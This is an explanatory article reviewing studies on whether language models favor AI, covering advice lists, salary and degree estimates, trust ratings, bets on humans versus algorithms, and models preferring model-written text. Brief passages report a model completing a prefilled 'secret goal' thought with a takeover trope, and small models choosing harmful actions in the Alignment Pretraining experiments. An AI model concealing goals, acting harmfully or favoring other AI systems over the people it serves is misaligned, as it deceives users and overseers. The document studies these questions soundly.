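# Do language models lean in favor of AI?

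## What would it mean for a language model to lean pro-AI?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them what to study, where to invest and whose judgment to rely on, and some of those questions concern AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of advice. AI appeared in about three quarters of the lists and usually ranked first. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms. Every model gave the human experts the higher average rating. The apparent preference for AI in the first study contradicts the lower trust in algorithms in the second only if a place at the top of a list and a trust rating measure the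 same thing.

A tilt is a systematic departure from a stated baseline, toward or against AI. A single gushing answer is not enough to show one, because models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different runs. Bo and colleagues therefore put each trust question to each model 100 times. The baseline is whatever the researcher compares the answers with. Without one, nobody can tell whether the facts warrant a model's enthusiasm for AI.

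### How a model comes to give an opinion

In pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, a language model learns to predict how text continues, using a vast stock of books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting such text well requires a model of the people in it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, the language model needs some representation of how Obama talks, and to continue a quarrel on a web forum, it needs to represent the aims and manners of the people quarreling. Such a simulated character is called a persona. At this stage the model has no single view of AI. It can express enthusiasm about AI when continuing an investor's newsletter and alarm when continuing a union leaflet.

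Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its parameters to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the many personas the model can simulate after pretraining. In their account, a user who asks for an opinion on AI gets the opinion the model predicts that character would give. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains why an answer can change when the character does.

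The last influence is the system prompt, a block of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the user's words in a conversation. It commonly tells the model that it is an AI assistant, but it can also assign another role, such as a cardiologist or a skeptical journalist. Without such a role, the model speaks as its default persona, the Assistant. System prompts also set the form of the answer. The one in the recommendation study required exactly five ranked items and forbade explanations and caveats, so models could not hedge.

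Questions about AI are unusual because the default persona is itself an AI and the training text contains many AIs, real and fictional. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4's reply began with a prewritten private thought about a secret goal that it should be careful not to reveal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", the stock goal of the runaway machine in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it probably came from the training text. Because the opening strongly suggested a villain, the test shows that the model can reproduce the trope, but not that it does so unprompted. The default persona can also speak as if it were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When asked whether people should trust machines, the persona may therefore answer as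 a machine, as a person, or as some mixture.

### Five things called "pro-AI"

The simplest kind of pro-AI lean is prominence, which is how often and how early a model mentions AI, whether or not that is warranted. A model that names machine learning first among promising careers gives AI prominence, and that ranking may be right. Trabelsi and colleagues decline to call their recommendation result a bias because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear.

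Inflated estimates are easier to judge because actual salaries are on record. If a job pays w and a model estimates ŵ, the signed percentage error is 100 × (ŵ − w) / w. The model may overestimate every salary, so its tilt toward AI is the error on AI jobs minus the error on comparable jobs outside AI. Suppose two such jobs each pay $100,000, and a model guesses $112,000 for the AI job and $105,000 for the other. The errors are 12% and 5%, so the tilt toward AI is 7 percentage points.

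A model shows favorable stated attitudes when it gives pro-AI answers to survey-style questions, such as whether AI will benefit the country or whether its spread is exciting or worrying. These answers usually can't be checked against a record, so researchers compare them with people's answers. Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa (2025), whose work Trabelsi and colleagues cite, found that models were more positive than people about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

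Trust in machines over people concerns the narrower question of whether an algorithm or a human expert deserves more confidence in the same job. Algorithm aversion means trusting an algorithm less than a human who performs equally well, and algorithm appreciation means trusting it more. Someone may expect AI to harm society and still prefer a program to a person for forecasting airport traffic.

Finally, a model can favor machines when it must pick, bet, rank or delegate. For instance, it may choose between two product descriptions, one written by a person and one by another model, without being asked what it thinks of AI. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to favor text written by models.

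Attitudes and trust ratings are stated preferences, meaning what a model says when asked directly. Bets and picks are revealed preferences. Economists distinguish the two because people don't always do what they say. House buyers, for example, may say they want a larger lot and then buy a smaller one. Bo and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, which was about 8.5 times as likely to side with the human expert when it rated trust as when it had to bet on the human or the algorithm. The model would have looked anti-AI to a researcher who ran only the rating test and pro-AI to one who ran only the betting test.

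The comparison is imperfect because the bets came with a record of each side's past predictions and the ratings did not. The two tests therefore differ in more than whether the model states an opinion or makes a choice. Bo and colleagues also caution that "preference" describes a pattern in the text a model generates and does not imply that the model wants anything.

### Four baselines

Researchers can choose from four kinds of baseline. Recorded facts, such as wages paid or degrees awarded, can show that an answer is wrong. Public opinion and expert opinion can show only that a model differs from a group of people, who may be mistaken. The model's own answers about a comparable subject show whether it favors AI in particular or technology in general. To account for a general preference for technology, Trabelsi and colleagues added an experiment that compares AI degree programs only with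 related computing programs.

The choice of baseline matters because the same answer can lean pro-AI relative to one baseline and not another. Suppose a model repeatedly answers that AI will have a somewhat positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same question for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

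| Baseline | What it holds | Verdict on the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | Nothing yet, since the 20 years have not passed | None possible |
| Public opinion | 17% expect a positive impact | Pro-AI |
| Expert opinion | 56% expect a positive impact | No tilt |
| The model's own answer about a comparable technology, such as gene editing | Depends on the model | Pro-AI only if it is warmer about AI |

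A model's answer is not neutral just because it agrees with the experts. Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences, people who had chosen to work on the technology. Public opinion also changes. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who want more regulation has risen six points since December 2025. If researchers compare a new model with an old poll, they may attribute a change in public opinion to bias in the model.

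Even when models are compared with a single group of experts, the result can depend on which average is used. The standard expert baseline for p(doom), the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 were asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but a minority of high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question. The 10% in its title makes the models look more fearful than the experts when compared with the experts' median, which is half as high, and less fearful when compared with their mean.

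*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among attendees surveyed before a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Compared with that, 10% looks complacent. But these people had chosen to attend, and they were surveyed more than two years after the researchers. Their question was also slightly different, and they chose among ranges instead of writing a number.

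### Why warmth, regulation and a high p(doom) can go together

Warmth toward AI, p(doom) and support for regulation are separate things, and someone with a high p(doom) or who supports regulation is not necessarily hostile to AI. Warmth is a judgment about what AI will probably do. A p(doom) is the probability someone gives to one extreme outcome, and a person can put 10% on catastrophe and most of the remaining 90% on great benefits. According to IFLScience, most respondents to the researchers' survey gave some weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Support for regulation is a view about what governments should do, given both AI's likely effects and the risk of catastrophe.

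Polls support this. In the Pew study, 56% of experts expected a positive impact, and 56% worried more that government would regulate too little than too much. Since these shares add up to 112%, at least 12% of the experts must hold both views, and possibly far more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured the overlap among the public directly and found that 43% of those who expected a very positive impact still wanted more regulation, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI, and most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Few wanted to stop AI altogether; more wanted to slow it down.

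Some of the people who build these systems combine these views in a stronger form. Evan Hubinger leads work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, at Anthropic, which develops Claude. He puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The same work cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A high estimate with that condition is an argument for a policy, but not necessarily an argument against the technology.

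Support for regulation is a poor sign that a model leans anti-AI. In Navigator Research's figures, 66% of Americans want more regulation and 12% want less, so a model that favors stricter rules is close to public opinion. A model that says AI is developing at about the right pace would depart from public opinion. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% chose "too fast" and 27% chose "about right".

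### Three answers on offer

One answer is that models favor AI. The strongest argument for this compares AI cases with non-AI cases that are alike in every recorded respect except the one under study. The models' estimates run higher for AI than for its matched counterparts. AI jobs may well pay more and AI degrees may well be growing, but the record already includes those differences. Trabelsi and colleagues, who hold this view, found the same direction in all 11 models, but they concede that the models are not independent and so do not amount to 11 separate confirmations. Their own evidence covers prominence and estimates, and they cite Bojic and Laurito for attitudes and choices.

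Another answer is that models have absorbed fear of AI. They learn from text that includes much science fiction and safety research about dangerous machines, and they could hardly predict it well without learning the expectations in it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, which they credit to Turner (2025), that if most descriptions of AI are negative, a model told that it is an AI may behave accordingly. They trained small models from scratch and found that those exposed to ordinary discussion of AI chose harmful actions more often than those whose training text had most of that discussion removed. This is good evidence that such text affects how models behave. However, the experiment concerns how a model expects an AI assistant to act, and a model could act badly while speaking warmly of AI. The 10% estimates of extinction risk are closer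 to evidence of an attitude, though they have the baseline problem already described.

The remaining answer is that models have no stable lean. A real lean should persist when the question or the model changes, and the trust study did not find one that did. The 2024 models it tested favored humans when rating trust but algorithms when betting. When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with newer models from the same families, the average gap in stated trust had shrunk to almost nothing, and the ratings favored the algorithm more often than before. The newer models mostly bet on whichever side had the better record, with only a borderline preference for algorithms.

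## Do models recommend AI too often and overrate its prospects?

The most direct evidence that models favor AI comes from three experiments in the revised 2026 version of the paper by Trabelsi and colleagues. The researchers asked 11 models for advice, salary estimates and estimates of how many students completed degree programs. Four of the models are closed, meaning that people can use them but not download them (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3). The other seven are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. In an earlier version, from January 2026, the researchers tested 17 mostly older models and drew bolder conclusions.

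### Advice lists

The advice prompts cover what to study, what work to do, where to invest and what kind of company to start. A typical prompt is "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" The models choose all five items themselves. Trabelsi and colleagues measured how many lists include AI and how high it ranks when included.

AI appears in 75% of the lists, at a mean rank of 1.23. An item placed at random in a list of five would average 3. A mean of 1.23 is possible only if AI comes first in at least 77% of the lists that include it, which is more than half of all the lists. Nearly all the study and startup lists include AI, but only 41% of the investment lists do.

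Nobody knows how often models should recommend AI, so Trabelsi and colleagues now treat this result only as a measure of AI's prominence and use the other two experiments to look for errors. In January they called the same pattern a bias. They argued that the closed models, which put AI in 70% of investment lists, contradicted more cautious experts. As evidence of expert opinion, they cited a financial stability report from the International Monetary Fund and a news story about the investor Michael Burry, who had warned of an AI bubble. Neither ranks sectors, and a risky sector can still be among the five most promising. They also argued that such uniform answers showed a rigid default instead of a real weighing of options, but the answers would be just as uniform if the question had an obvious answer.

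The wording of the prompts makes AI an especially likely answer. The January set has 100 prompts: five questions on each of the four subjects, each worded five ways. The wordings pair "top" with "right now", "best" with "currently", "leading" with "at the moment", "strongest" with "these days" and "most promising" with "at present", so all of them are about what is in demand today. The paraphrases show that the result does not depend on a single adjective, but they provide little evidence about the advice models would give on a retiree's savings or a career that has to last 30 years.

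The choice of questions also affects the differences between subjects. Two of the five investment questions in the January set ask for asset classes and portfolio strategies, where the usual answers are bonds or diversification, for example, and AI hardly fits. A model that named AI in every list of investment sectors and themes, but in no other investment list, would score 40%. The low figure for investments may reflect the questions more than any caution about AI. AI is a more natural answer to the startup questions, since two of the five ask for software ideas.

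Other researchers have tested models as investment advisers. Trabelsi and colleagues cite Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), *Biased echoes*; Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), *Are generative AI agents effective personalized financial advisors?*; and Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Are LLMs rational investors?* The reported problems include riskier portfolios, reinforcement of investors' existing biases and a tendency to recommend the same asset class to users in very different situations. According to Trabelsi and colleagues, none of these studies examined whether models favor AI as an investment. Still, the repeated asset class suggests that models fall back on default answers in general, and AI may be one of them.

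The advice prompts include no requests for bad options. Such requests would help distinguish a favorable opinion of AI from a stock answer. A model that rates AI highly should leave it off a list of the five most overrated investments, but a model that merely gives AI as a stock answer could include it.

### AI as a default answer

An experiment in the January version comes close to that test. A language model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Texts the model treats as similar tend to have representations that point in similar directions. Trabelsi and colleagues extracted the representations of 14 field names, such as "Artificial Intelligence", "Earth Science" and "Physics", and of 30 short phrases about academic fields in general. Ten phrases are positive ("The leading academic discipline"), ten neutral ("A field of study") and ten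 negative ("The most pathetic academic field").

For each field g and each set of phrases V, they computed the average similarity

S_V(g) = (1/|V|) × Σ s(g, v), summed over the phrases v in V.

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then ranked the 14 fields by this score in each of 12 open-weight models. Outsiders cannot access the representations of closed models.

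AI had the best average rank for all three sets of phrases: 1.75 for the positive ones, 1.92 for the neutral ones and 1.58 for the negative ones. If the representation of AI carried approval, AI should have been much closer to "the leading academic discipline" than to "the most pathetic academic field". Instead, it ranked slightly higher for the negative phrases than for the positive ones, and the order of the other fields also hardly changed.

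Trabelsi and colleagues conclude that AI is central, meaning that its representation lies near almost any phrase about academic fields, whether positive or negative. They suggest that this could make AI a default answer when a prompt asks for a field. Similarly, someone asked to name a fruit may say "apple" without liking apples best.

Even reading the ranking as a sign of centrality may go too far. The top six fields all have two-word names (Artificial Intelligence, Earth Science, Computer Science and three branches of engineering), while the eight below them, from Archaeology down to Physics, all have one-word names. The split is the same for positive, neutral and negative phrases. Since the phrases are several words long, the measure may partly reflect the form of a field's name instead of its meaning.

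Among the two-word names, AI's lead is small. It outranked Earth Science for the positive phrases in 9 of the 12 models, which could happen by chance. If closeness on this measure led to recommendations, we would expect models to recommend earth science far more readily than physics or statistics. Trabelsi and colleagues themselves warn that representations tend to cluster in a narrow part of the space, which makes cosine similarity a rough guide to meaning.

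### Salaries

The salary experiment compares each answer with a recorded salary. Trabelsi and colleagues used data from H-1B visa applications from fiscal years 2023 to 2025. These visas let US employers hire foreign professionals for jobs that normally require a degree. Employers must file details of each job with the Labor Department, which publishes them.

They had one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, score how clearly each job title indicated AI work, and dropped the ambiguous ones. A human expert who judged 200 of the remaining titles without seeing the scores agreed with the model on 190. They then matched each full-time AI job with a full-time non-AI job from the same fiscal year, occupation, state, industry and wage level (an official grade of seniority). This produced 1,002 jobs of each kind.

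The models received each job's title, occupation, city and state, industry code and number of positions, and estimated its yearly salary. The signed percentage error averaged 11.03% for AI jobs and 3.51% for the matched non-AI jobs, so the models overestimated AI salaries by 7.52 percentage points more. For a job with a recorded salary of $150,000, these average errors would produce an estimate of about $166,500 if it were an AI job and $155,300 if it were not.

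The 95% confidence interval for the tilt, which allows for chance in the choice of records, runs from 6.2 to 8.8 points. The tilt remains when the analysis is changed, rising to 8.5 points if every group of matched jobs gets equal weight and to 7.7 if the model that sorted the titles is left out. All 11 models overestimated AI jobs by more than the jobs they were matched with, with tilts from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

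Matched jobs can still differ in other details, such as the city, so a difference in error may not come from the title. To isolate the title's effect, Trabelsi and colleagues swapped the titles in the 495 groups that contained exactly one AI job and one non-AI job. Each model estimated the salary of each job under both titles, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. On average, the AI title raised the estimate by 10.17%.

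Part of that rise is justified, because the AI jobs in these pairs had recorded wages 2.66% higher than their partners'. Percentages compound, so the excess comes from dividing one ratio by the other:

1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.073

Suppose a non-AI job pays $100,000. Based on the recorded gap, its AI counterpart would pay $102,660, but its title raises the models' estimate to $110,170, which is 7.3% higher.

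The swap shows that the job title itself affects the estimate. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that the word "AI" is responsible, because they replaced the whole title. Changing "software engineer" to "machine learning scientist", for example, also suggests a research job and perhaps a doctorate. There is also no record of what the same job would have paid under the other title, so the conclusion that the models overshoot depends entirely on the 2.66%.

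### What the wage records leave out

Trabelsi and colleagues describe their recorded wage as the "prevailing wage", a legal minimum that can be lower than what the employer pays. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* page defines it as the average wage of similarly employed workers in a given occupation and area. An H-1B employer must pay that amount or the wage it pays its own comparable workers, whichever is higher.

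The U.S. Department of Labor derives four wage levels from a large survey of employers, according to its proposed rule *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026). Level I, for beginners, is the mean wage of the lowest-paid third of workers in the occupation and area, or roughly the 17th percentile. Level IV, for the most experienced, is the mean of the upper two-thirds, or roughly the 67th percentile. Levels II and III are at about the 34th and 50th percentiles. The survey leaves out overtime and year-end bonuses.

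A machine learning engineer and an ordinary software developer in the same city can both be classified as software developers at Level II. The government table then gives them the same prevailing wage, even if the engineer earns $50,000 more. Because the study matches jobs on occupation and level, it compares jobs whose prevailing wages are nearly equal by construction. If the record is the prevailing wage, it mostly leaves out any real advantage of AI jobs, contrary to one argument for a pro-AI tilt.

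The 2.66% gap would then have little to do with AI. The study matched jobs by state, but prevailing wages also differ between cities in the same state and change over time. The wage year runs from July to June, according to the law firm BAL's *Highlights from the OFLC’s prevailing wage data update for 2025-26* (2025), whereas the federal fiscal year starts in October. Two jobs from the same fiscal year can therefore fall under different wage tables, and the tables can differ a lot. Envoy Global, an immigration-services firm, reports that the mean wage for software developers in the Santa Clara area of California rose 13% in one update, from $199,805 to $226,512.

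If jobs with AI titles pay about 10% more than other jobs in the same occupation, place and level, the models' response to the title swap is correct and the 7.3% excess comes from the benchmark. The models were asked for the yearly salary, with no mention of a legal minimum, so it would be natural to estimate actual pay. The U.S. Department of Labor argues that the current prevailing wage levels are too low and proposes raising them to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles. The department is defending its own proposal, but if it is right, a model that estimated actual pay would overshoot the prevailing wage for non-AI jobs too. That would fit the 3.51% error on those jobs, but it would not explain why the error on AI jobs is three times as large.

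The objection may rest on an error in the paper's description. Trabelsi and colleagues kept only applications in which the employer offered a single salary rather than a range. That filter makes most sense if they compared the estimates with the offered salary. If they did, the 2.66% would measure the premium for AI skills among matched H-1B jobs, since an offered salary can include such a premium. The applications contain both figures, so anyone with the data could repeat the analysis with each.

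Whichever wage the study used, it has another problem. It matched jobs on wage level but did not give the models that level. Suppose that senior jobs pay $180,000 and junior ones $120,000, and that two-thirds of AI jobs are senior but only one-third of non-AI jobs are. A model given these figures, but not the level of a particular job, would do best to estimate $160,000 for AI jobs and $140,000 for the rest. When the study matched a senior AI job with a senior non-AI job, the model's estimate would be 11% too low for the AI job and 22% too low for the other. The model would look biased even though it had made the best possible use of the information it had. The title swap has the same weakness, because changing a job's title can change the seniority a model infers.

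The January version did not match jobs on wage level, so this effect should have been absent or much weaker there. Models still overestimated AI salaries by more than other salaries, with a gap of 10.3 points for closed models and 4.2 for open-weight ones. Hidden seniority is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the two versions also differ in their models and records.

The large gap between closed and open-weight models did not reappear in the revised version, where the title swap raised estimates by 9.5% in closed models and 10.5% in open-weight ones, and the largest salary tilt was in an open-weight model. In the January paper, the introduction gives closed models as recommending AI 1.7 times as often as open-weight ones, but the table shows 88% against 75%, a ratio of 1.17. Trabelsi and colleagues suggested in January that the post-training of commercial models might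 reward AI as a safe, modern-sounding answer. The newer figures give no particular reason to single out commercial models, but they don't show which stage of training produces the lean toward AI.

### Degree counts

The third experiment avoids the wage problem because it uses counts of graduates, which aren't affected by legal minimums or hidden bonuses. Trabelsi and colleagues used federal records of how many degrees and other awards each US college program conferred from 2022 to 2024. They compared AI programs with programs in 15 related computing subjects, such as computer science and information security. The sample has 304 yearly counts for AI programs and 304 for the others.

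They matched programs on year, type of award, region, college size and whether the college was public or private. They also matched on whether the program had a record for the previous year and roughly how many awards it had conferred then. The models received the previous year's count and a description of the program and the college, but not the college's name. They then estimated the current year's count.

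An ordinary percentage error would not work, because 209 of the 608 counts were zero and nothing can be divided by zero. For an actual count y and an estimate ŷ, Trabelsi and colleagues used

e = log((1 + ŷ) / (1 + y)),

which is zero for an exact estimate and positive for one that is too high. After they adjusted for the previous year's count and converted the result back from logarithms, the ratio of estimate to fact was 28% higher for AI programs than for matched ones. The confidence interval runs from 13% to 46%.

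That 28% can correspond to very few students. If two programs had no graduates and a model estimates 1 for the computing program and 1.57 for the AI program, the adjusted ratios are 2 and 2.57, a difference of 28%. In a program with 100 graduates, the same difference would require an estimate about 29 graduates too high. Because a third of the counts are zero, the headline figure depends heavily on small errors about programs with no graduates.

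Many AI programs are also new and may not have produced any graduates yet. Among eligible programs, 73% of the AI ones had a record for the previous year, compared with 93% of the non-AI ones. When Trabelsi and colleagues kept only programs with such a record, the overestimate fell by half, to 15%, with an interval that barely excludes zero. They conclude that the programs' age explains part of the original overestimate.

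The yearly results are uneven:

| Year | Counts in the sample | Extra overestimate for AI programs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 146 | 18% | −10% to 54% |
| 2023 | 194 | 8% | −11% to 31% |
| 2024 | 268 | 54% | 27% to 89% |

Only the 2024 result is statistically significant on its own. The models may have expected a surge in AI degrees that had not yet shown up among graduates, but three years of data can't distinguish that from chance, and Trabelsi and colleagues do not claim a trend.

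The effect remains in closer comparisons. It is 39% against computer science programs alone, and 33% between AI and other computing programs at the same college. Both estimates rest on small samples, of 84 and 116 counts, and have wide intervals. Since the direction holds even against the most similar programs, the models seem to expect somewhat more of AI programs than the records justify, but the size of the excess is much less certain than the 28% figure makes it seem.

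The models also differ far more here than in the salary test. Claude Sonnet 5 overestimates by 92% and Qwen3.6-27B by 7%, and for five of the 11 models the interval includes zero. The published figures show only a weak link between the two tests. Their rank correlation is 0.2, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. If a single enthusiasm for AI lay behind both tests, the models that most overrate AI salaries should also most overrate AI degrees. Yet Grok 4.3 has the third-largest salary tilt and the second-smallest degree tilt, while Llama-3.3-70B is second from the bottom on salaries and third from the top on degrees. Eleven models are too few to rule out a stronger link, but for now a model's salary tilt is a poor guide to how it will judge AI in another setting.

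## Do models side with machines when they judge predictions, texts and people?

Several other experiments require a model to choose between a machine and a person, which estimating a salary or degree does not. Their results are mixed and depend in large part on whether the model sees a track record, a piece of writing or only a label.

### Trust ratings

Bo and colleagues adapted their trust test from Castelo, Bos and Lehmann's (2019) study of people. Each model received a list of 27 tasks. For each task, it rated its trust in a suitable human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100. The tasks ranged from piloting a plane, where the expert was a pilot, to recommending music, where the expert was a radio DJ. The trust gap is the expert's rating minus the algorithm's, so it is positive when the model rates the human higher.

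In mid-2024, the average gap ranged from 5.1 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.7 for Llama 3 70B. Five of the eight models trusted the human more in all 27 tasks, whereas the people in the earlier study did so in 77% of tasks. The gap averaged 21.2 points for smaller models and 15.7 for larger ones. The larger models also agreed more closely with people about which tasks most needed a human.

These gaps probably don't show algorithm aversion, because the prompt included no information about how well the human or the algorithm performs. Many people would rather fly with a pilot than with "an algorithm" of unknown quality, and they may be right. The prompt also gave the human a profession but included no details about the algorithm.

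Bo and colleagues tested this imbalance by describing the algorithm as a specialist too, such as an autonomous driving algorithm for driving a car. The gap shrank, but every model still trusted the human more. When they called the algorithm an "LLM agent", meaning a language model that carries out tasks, the gap grew. The 2024 models therefore rated systems like themselves lower than an unspecified algorithm, the opposite of what a bias toward similar systems would produce.

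### Bets on a track record

In the betting test, each model saw ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the actual outcomes. It then had to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm to get the next case right. Bo and colleagues based the test on an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people avoided betting on an algorithm after they had seen it make mistakes.

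One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, no better than chance. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials and the human in the other half. The model had to work out from the records which was better. In a sample prompt about heart disease, the algorithm is right for nine of ten patients and the cardiologist for six.

The algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that always backed the better predictor would bet on the algorithm half the time. The eight models together bet on it in 69.9% of trials about students' performance and 69.6% of trials about whether offenders would reoffend. Choosing the algorithm every time it was better would account for only 50 of those roughly 70 percentage points. The other 20 must come from trials in which the human was better, so the models picked the worse predictor in at least about 40% of those trials.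 The lean was weakest for heart disease, where the models chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the rest.

Bo and colleagues repeated two of the six tasks with two algorithms instead of a human and an algorithm, to check whether the layout of the prompt caused the lean. Taken together, the models showed no consistent preference for either algorithm, so the lean seems to come from presenting one predictor as human and the other as a machine. It appeared in most of the 48 combinations of model and task. In 35 of them, the model was significantly more likely to bet correctly when the algorithm was the stronger predictor, compared with only three where it was significantly more likely to do so when the human was stronger.

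The models' bets don't follow the common view that machines suit objective tasks and people suit subjective ones. People in the Castelo study rated diagnosing a disease among the most objective tasks and predicting reoffending among the more subjective, yet the models leaned toward the algorithm least on diagnosis and nearly the most on reoffending. Bo and colleagues mention training that teaches models to work with other software as one possible cause, but they did not test it.

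### The rerun with newer models

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The bets improved greatly. For each round, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Its coefficients translate into these chances of a correct bet on a typical task:

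| Models | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

The remaining difference between human and algorithm is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). But the test has also become too easy to reveal much, because a model that almost always picks the predictor with the better record has little room to show a lean. The change is smaller when measured in odds. In 2024, the smaller models' odds of a correct bet were 7.7 times as high when the better predictor was the algorithm as when it was the human. In 2026, they were 4.3 times as high.

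A harder test would give both predictors the same track record. Any consistent preference for one of them would then be a lean, and would exactly match the definitions of algorithm aversion and appreciation. Bo and colleagues did not run this test, so the bets in their study show how far a lean can override strong evidence, but not how models choose when the evidence is balanced.

The trust ratings changed even more. Only GPT-5 had a statistically significant average gap, in favor of the algorithm, yet all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would predict. The average can stay near zero even when the algorithm usually gets the higher rating, because the human may lead by more on the remaining tasks. For example, if a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on two tasks and the human 10 points higher on a third, the average gap is zero. This fits Bo and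 colleagues' observation that the newer models still preferred human experts for subjective tasks and those that call for interpretation.

The mismatch between ratings and bets has therefore reversed, and the newer models now favor humans less when they rate trust than when they bet. Bo and colleagues suggest that the newer models reason better and that their training text may reflect warmer public views of algorithms, but they can't tell which explanation matters. Because the direction changed in about 18 months, the 2024 trust ratings are poor evidence about current models. Developers have also released more models since the rerun.

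### Choosing between human and model prose

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without telling them whether a human or a model had written each text. The researchers collected descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. The models wrote their own versions, then chose between the human's text and a model's text about the same item.

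The writing models worked from different material in each case. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and the writing model turned the list into prose. For papers, the model received the full text without the abstract. It also had a length limit, because its abstracts would otherwise have been two to three times as long as the originals. For films, it received only the title and year.

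The choosing models did not rate the writing. They had to recommend a product or a film to buy, or a paper to include in a literature review. Thirteen research assistants made the same kinds of choices, also without knowing who had written what. Both groups picked the item with the model-written text at these rates:

| Item | Writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
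| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the difference between models' and people's preference for AI-written text, because a preference that people share may reflect better writing. By that measure, the bias is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions, 12 for its film summaries and roughly zero for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

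The human baseline comes from only six assistants for each kind of item, and they could also answer that they had no preference. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a preprint of the study, Laurito and colleagues included those answers in the total when they calculated how often people chose the model's text, but they excluded trials in which a model made no clear choice. Excluding the no-preference answers too raises the rate at which people chose GPT-4's text from 60% to 65% for abstracts and from 28% to 30% for product descriptions.

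The preprint also offers evidence against sales talk as the explanation. One prompt asked the writing model to make the product attractive to buyers and another did not. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 88% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second. But Qwen1.5-4B, the smallest of the choosing models, picked GPT-4's texts only 52% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that none of the texts named its author. The models may have responded to style without recognizing any text as machine-written. Yu added that human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished, in which case part of the preference would reflect quality. Models trained to communicate effectively might also favor text that communicates effectively.

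Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. If clear communication explained the models' choices, the human judges should have chosen similarly. They accepted that the cause may be a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes the item itself seem better, but they still consider this an error because the style of a description is weak evidence of a product's quality.

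The reply is convincing for products, because both texts describe the same object from the same facts and people preferred the seller's version. It is less convincing for papers and films, where people also leaned toward GPT-4's texts. The film comparison is also weaker because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the two versions could differ in what they revealed about the plot as well as in style.

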